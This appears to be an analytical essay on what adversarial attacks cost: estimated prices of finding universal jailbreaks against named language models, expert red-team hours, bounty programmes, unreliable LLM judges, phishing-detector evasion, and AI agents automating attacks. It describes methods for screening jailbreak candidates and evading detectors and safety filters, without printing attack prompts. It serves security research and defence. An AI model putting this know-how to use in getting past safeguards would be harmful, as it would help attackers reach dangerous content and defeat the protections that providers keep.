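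The running times are easier to convert into money. For 200 requests, GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, and the template attack took about half an hour to an hour. If renting the processor costs $1 an hour, GCG costs 1.5 to 5 cents per request and the template attack costs at most about half a cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, but a few cents per request is too little to deter them. An attacker targeting a hosted chatbot pays the provider's price per token, regardless of how many operations the answer takes.

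### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Suppose each try costs $0.02 and has a 1% chance of success, regardless of what happened before. The attacker needs 100 tries on average, so the expected cost is

$0.02 / 0.01 = $2

There is a 37% chance that the first 100 tries all fail. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success should budget for 299 tries, or $5.98.

An attacker with a serious project needs many answers, so a prompt that works repeatedly is more useful than one that works once by luck. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the price of a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as explosives or cyberattacks. Finding one takes more than a single success, because the attacker has to check that it is reliable.

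To continue the example, suppose that one candidate prompt in 100 is reusable and that a full check takes 100 tries, or $2. Fully checking each candidate in turn would cost $200 on average to find a reusable one. An attacker could instead try each candidate eight times and run the other 92 tries only on the promising ones. If 10% of the candidates pass this screening, including every reusable one, the average candidate takes 17.2 tries and the expected cost falls to $34.40.

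Timm and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, use a formula of this kind:

cost = price per try × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × candidates per success × redundancy

Here, s is the share of candidates that pass a screening of eight tries, and 103 is the number of tries needed to confirm that a candidate is reliable. The last term corrects for near-duplicates. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models, along with 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. The table shows the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak.

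| Field | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

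The leaderboard's headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is an average, calculated by dividing the total spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks found (63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini). An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and has to pay for the failed attempts before it.

No combination worked reliably in any field against the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues put the cost for each at over $14,200 as well. This bound uses the standard rule that if none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The bound applies only to the kind of candidates they tested, and it is the same for every model even though the providers charge different prices, so it can't show which of the two models is harder to break.

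The estimates also depend on how strictly Timm and colleagues graded the answers. Compared with human judgements, their automatic grading missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%. An attacker satisfied with a true rate of 75% would probably find a jailbreak for less.

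### Duplicates, reuse and bans

The $2 figure in the first example is correct only if the tries are independent. Suppose instead that each jailbreak idea has a 10% chance of being good, and that prompts based on a good idea work 10% of the time, while prompts based on a bad one never work. The first try still has a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who tries 100 versions of one idea succeeds only about 10% of the time, compared with 63% if the tries were independent. If the attacker gives up on each idea after ten failures and doesn't run out of ideas, the expected cost of a successful jailbreak is about $3.

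Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring how many techniques the successful candidates share. If ten candidates succeed and all are essentially the same, the correction multiplies the cost by ten. If two succeed and half of their combined techniques are common to both, it multiplies the cost by 1.5. This makes sense for predicting how many separate weaknesses a model has. But an attacker who picks at random from the same 1,000 candidates will find a near-duplicate as quickly as a distinct one, so the correction overstates that attacker's cost.

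The number of times a jailbreak can be reused can matter more than any of this. If the $34.40 jailbreak works for 1,000 requests, each request costs about 5 cents, including 2 cents for the query. If the developer blocks it after ten, each costs $3.46, which is more than the $2 it would cost to start afresh every time. OpenAI tests its GPT-6 Astra model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which should make old ones less useful.

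Bans add a cost separate from the price of queries. If each failed try has a 2% chance of getting the attacker's account banned, and a new account costs $5, an attacker who fails 99 times on average before succeeding can expect about two bans, which raise the expected cost from $2 to $11.90. A provider can also keep the account open but treat it with more suspicion. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, so one failure can make the next more likely. The leaderboard's formula has no term for bans or for this added suspicion.

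### Hours of expert time

Random search is a poor model of a skilled attacker. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 combinations that Timm and colleagues' expert chose (77%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 2%. The dollar estimates don't include pay for the expert, whose experience made each candidate far more likely to work.

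The UK's AI Security Institute instead measures the time its own testers need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using an attack that was already public. The later model took them over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the attack was new. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

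Xander Davies, who works on these tests, calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that the latest models from different providers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

At an assumed $200 an hour, 10 minutes of expert time costs $33 and 7 hours cost $1,400. The leaderboard's $14,200 would pay for 71 hours. More recent evidence suggests that an expert could break a well-defended model in much less time than that. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The leaderboard's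 failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person would need to spend $14,200.

The institute's testers had help that an outsider wouldn't get. For tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI removed some guardrails from the versions of its models it gave them and switched off part of its enforcement. Anthropic let government testers see the scores that its filters assign, so they could tell when they were getting closer to evading them. An outsider would probably need more hours, and a novice would need many more. The recorded hours also don't reflect what the testers already knew, since Davies's team had been breaking models for two years.

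In bounty programmes, developers reward people who report jailbreaks. The reward is what the developer is willing to pay, which can be very different from the cost of the work, so it may not be a reliable market price. If 100 people each spend 20 hours on a challenge and one wins $10,000, the winner earns $500 an hour, but the average across the group is $5 an hour.

Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne. It has also drafted a severity scale that rates effort in bands instead of dollars. One score covers the work needed to turn a known jailbreak into an attack, and another covers how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public technique gets the highest score for ease of obtaining it, and one that takes months of specialist work can get zero. Broad bands seem sensible when nobody can give a reliable price, but a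 defender can't compare them directly with the attacker's potential gain.

### Simpler tests and estimates that go out of date

All these measures depend on deciding whether an attack succeeded, which is harder for a chatbot than for an image classifier. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports a dispute over an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic responded that some of the answers hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

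Language models that act as judges also make mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues compared six judging set-ups with human labels on 2,000 answers, and the set-ups missed between 6% and 52% of the harmful ones. The judge they chose missed 18% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. If those rates applied to an attack with a 1% chance of success, the judge would flag nearly 5% of tries as successes, and only about one in six of those would be real. The estimated cost per success would then be $0.42 instead of $2.

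Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tests that avoid such problems because they don't need a judge. A study could check whether a model can be made to use slurs, which is easier to verify than whether an answer is harmful. Developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, so that researchers know a successful attack exists and can measure how efficiently a method finds one. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to favour open models, because a company can change a hosted model at any time and make earlier results impossible to repeat.

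They acknowledge the objection that simple tests can miss real threats. A deployed chatbot has filters and monitors its users, and people have found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. A method that finds hidden keys efficiently may be useless against such a system, and its query count does not account for bans or expert pay. Simple tests seem most useful for comparing search methods, much as a fixed ε is useful for comparing defences of image classifiers.

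Cost estimates are also limited to the attacks that somebody tried. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a particular version of a model, but a failed search can't rule out a cheaper method. The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's answers, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. The best-defended models also seem most vulnerable to these attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts and finds that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises almost never work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This technique may replace some of the expert hours that AISI had been counting.

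Defences are improving too. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If each try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries to succeed once against Astra, up from 2.4 against Sol.

An attacker's gain from a jailbreak can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a capability that no other tool offered. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate zero on Anthropic's scale.

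## Phishing: what observed attackers do and what it costs them

Most of the costs in these studies come from researchers' assumptions about attackers. Researchers can check those assumptions against real phishing pages, because attackers put thousands online every day and security companies collect many of them. A phishing page imitates a familiar website, such as a shop's or a bank's, so that visitors type in their passwords or card details. Browsers and security products use machine learning to block these pages, so phishers have a reason to evade the models.

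### What a commercial detector struggled with

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods researchers study. Most white-box attacks, including projected gradient descent, depend on gradients, which show how a small change to each input value would affect a model's output. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from the phishing detector it runs for its customers.

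*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares a page's appearance with stored copies of well-known brands' websites and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. The detector blocks pages with high scores, treats those with low scores as harmless, and sends the rest to a queue for human analysts.

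In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data, which the researchers put down to ordinary variation that its developers couldn't have predicted. They examined a small subset of the rest more closely and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used decades-old tricks that take little effort, and the researchers found no sign that any phisher had computed a gradient.

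A distance constraint doesn't fit phishing pages well, because a phisher can build the page from scratch. It has to look enough like the real brand to convince a visitor, but the phisher loses nothing by changing thousands of pixels.

### Pages that neither sample contains

The 9,000 pages are a poor sample for finding skilled attackers, because someone who could compute an effective perturbation would aim for a low score, and pages with low scores never reach the analysts. A screenshot also doesn't show how somebody designed the page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out real attackers using gradients unnoticed. The evidence supports only the conclusion that simple tricks still cause trouble for a modern detector.

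In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) spent ten months studying a different kind of sample, made up of phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies and that the recipients had then reported. This sample includes messages that the filters missed completely, but only if a person recognised them. Neither study includes the messages phishers most want to send, which fool both the filters and the reader.

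Boulila and colleagues had to build their own tool to get around cloaking, in which a website shows its phishing page to victims and something harmless to security scanners. A phisher who uses cloaking doesn't have to alter the phishing page, so the perturbation is zero under every norm, even though setting up the cloaking takes work.

Evidence from other fields has similar gaps. elShehaby and Matrawy repeat the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents, but companies that don't monitor their models for attacks will have few to report.

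### From editing a page to reaching inside the detector

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) ranks attacks by where the attacker has to act. The table shows the three places for an example phishing page with a 40-character web address.

| Where the attacker acts | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The web page | Shorten the address to 20 characters | Control of their own page |
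| The step that turns the page into features | Record a length of 20 although the address still has 40 | Write access to part of the detector |
| The model's input | Record a length of 0, which no address can have | Write access after the detector has checked the features for errors |

The cost rises from the top of the table to the bottom because the attacker needs deeper access. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan use this ranking to defend earlier research on feature-space attacks, since an attacker who can write to the detector doesn't need a web page that matches the altered features. They are right, but such an attacker could usually overwrite the verdict itself. The paper leaves that option out because it isn't an attack on the model, but that difference wouldn't matter to a phisher.

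Their typical phisher knows some of the features the detector uses but can't query it or see its decisions. They argue that phishers won't invest much in evasion, since a page becomes useless once it is blocklisted and visitors may not fall for it anyway. The phisher therefore makes a few plausible edits, which take seconds and a few lines of code, and hopes they help.

The researchers tested 12 attacks against 18 detectors, repeating each test 50 times with different samples of the data. Their summary says the low-effort attacks reduced detection by 3–10%, but some detectors did much worse. On one of the two datasets, the share of phishing pages caught by a simple linear detector fell from 86% to 36%, and two stronger detectors fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, the best detector showed no statistically significant change.

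Guessing can also make a phishing page easier to detect. One detector that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original pages but about 84% of the altered ones, because the edits had made the addresses look more suspicious.

Attacks inside the detector usually did far more damage, and those on the model's input defeated most of the detectors that used all the features. But even a small drop in detection can be valuable to a phisher. If a phisher puts up 1,000 pages and the detector blocks 95% of them, 50 get through. If a few minutes of editing lowers the detection rate to 85%, 150 get through, three times as many. The more powerful attacks require breaking into somebody's computer first.

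*SpacePhish* ranks attacks by cost but gives no prices. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan ask other researchers to find ways of measuring human effort, because the usual measure counts queries, and their low-cost attacks use none and would be counted as having no cost.

### Whether visitors notice

A phisher has to deceive people as well as get past the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) compares people's reactions to ordinary phishing pages and to pages altered to evade a detector, using 7,050 responses from two user studies.

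| Type of page | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Legitimate, shown with ordinary phishing pages | 86% |
| Legitimate, shown with altered phishing pages | 88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Altered phishing, all | 62% |
| Altered phishing, collected from the web | 63% |

People were better at spotting the altered pages. They also wrongly flagged slightly fewer legitimate pages, so a general increase in suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. Evading the detector therefore loses the phisher some victims. In the example above, suppose one person visits each page that gets through. The 50 unaltered pages fool about 25 people (49%), and the 150 altered ones fool 57 (38%). The edits are still worthwhile, but they only slightly more than double the number of victims, although three times as many pages get through. If the edits had lowered detection only from 95% to 94%, 60 pages would have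 got through and fooled about 23 people, so the phisher would have done better to leave the pages alone.

These averages hide large differences between pages. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that a commercial detector had failed to block, without telling them that the study was about phishing. People who expect phishing are less likely to fall for it, but only two of the 17 earlier user studies they reviewed had clearly avoided revealing their topic. Most of the pages available to the researchers were badly made, and participants easily recognised some of the ones they saw. But the best pages deceived most participants, including IT experts. Phishers can discard bad pages, just as they can discard bad emails, so the best pages matter more than the average.

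### The access that practitioners report

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access, such as the training data, the model and its outputs. It compared their answers with the access that published attacks require.

Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or do neither. Grosse and colleagues found that, even where outsiders had access, studies of black-box evasion assume impractical numbers of queries. Research on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, likewise assumes that the attacker controls too much of the data. Real datasets also often have fewer features than those used in research. This could make published attacks look stronger than they would be in practice, since elShehaby and Matrawy's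 attacks on intrusion detectors generally succeeded more often when there were more features.

Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they studied were possible in some of the companies, and some published attacks need few queries. The survey covers only access that companies knowingly give to outsiders, so it misses break-ins and leaks. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the answers may not represent the whole industry.

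An attacker may not be able to use many queries even on a public platform such as Facebook. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block large-scale activity, including most attempts to learn about the detector by repeated testing. The final decision combines several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer whose post disappears an hour later may not know which layer removed it, or whether machine learning was involved.

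### Attacks without a plausible attacker

Many papers call their attacks "real-world". Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reserve the term for attacks carried out with harmful intent against a business, government or other organisation. They examined eight prominent cases, most of them from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that few met this standard. In some, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal or would not have reached it at all. In others, academics had run the attack without malice, or somebody had found a weakness and reported it to the company.

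One case is a hat with a printed pattern that stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. The pattern worked much less well on systems it wasn't designed for, and any human guard who saw a strange sticker on someone's forehead would know the person was hiding something. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record, just as someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

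An attack on the antivirus program Cylance is harder to dismiss. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found strings of text that it associated with trusted programs, and added them to malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. Lowd and Meek had studied essentially the same trick in spam. Anyone could buy the product and analyse it at home, and malware authors had an obvious reason to do so. Raff and colleagues accept that a more robust model was one of the few workable defences.

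Their general advice is to compare the cost of attacks with the cost of the defence. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust, the defence breaks even when

z = A × p

This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all mistakes do equal harm. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The acceptable loss rises to about 8.7 points if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Neither calculation includes the extra expense of training a robust model.

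Raff and colleagues also left out attacks that people carried out without algorithms. This is reasonable for judging the risk from gradient-based methods, but it excludes the kind of simple manual evasion found in the phishing data.

### The price of expertise

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered just expenses. None measured human effort, and the attack papers usually counted queries instead.

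A query count can reveal little, as a 2021 contest shows. Competitors had to alter phishing pages until a set of detectors accepted them, and ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports the results.

| Place | Score (maximum 70) | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 7 | 36 | 129 |
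| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

The competitor in ninth place used over 300 times as many queries as the winner and achieved almost nothing. The organisers had needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, even though their testers partly knew how the system worked. The third-place competitor, Ryan Reeves, started by finding a way to recreate the phishing page faithfully with JavaScript, which takes knowledge of web pages rather than of machine learning.

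Of the four competitors with perfect scores, Reeves was the first to submit a solution and the winner was the last. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their expertise. If a query cost one cent and an expert's time cost $100 an hour, Reeves's 288 extra queries would have cost $2.88, so saving two minutes of work would have more than made up for them. The order of submission doesn't show how many hours anyone spent, though, since the winner may have started later.

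Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that makes a similar point about crime as a business. Computing the adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature is expensive. This is the development cost that a malware author can spread over thousands of programs.

### AI agents as cheaper experts

AI agents could reduce the cost of this expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can do the work of researchers who break defences against adversarial images. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to write a program that produces images the defence gets wrong. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from published research and 24 from a self-study course. Teachers had rewritten the 24 course implementations to be easy to analyse.

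| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on published defences | 54% | 21% |

The published defences were harder to break partly because research code is messy. Carlini and colleagues started with 211 suitable papers but could get the code from only 46 to work, and gave up on most of the others after a few hours each. Giving an agent a paper that explained how to break a particular defence didn't significantly improve its success rate. The agents seem to have struggled mainly to put attacks into practice, which fits the comment that engineering is the expensive part.

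These scores date from March 2025. AI models have become far better at programming since then, so today's agents would probably break many more of the defences. A higher score would mean an attacker could pay for computing time instead of a specialist, although the benchmark doesn't report what each attempt costs. The benchmark also tests mostly white-box attacks on images, the attacks with the least evidence of criminal use. UK AISI's automated search for universal jailbreaks is closer to what a criminal might want.

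Cheaper expertise can also make an old kind of attack profitable against more people. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan cite a success rate of barely 10% for spear-phishing, which targets particular people with tailored messages. If each message takes $20 of a skilled writer's time and a success brings in $100, the sender loses $10 per message on average. The attack is profitable only against people from whom a success would bring in more than $200. If a language model can write an equally convincing message for 50 cents, that threshold falls to $5.
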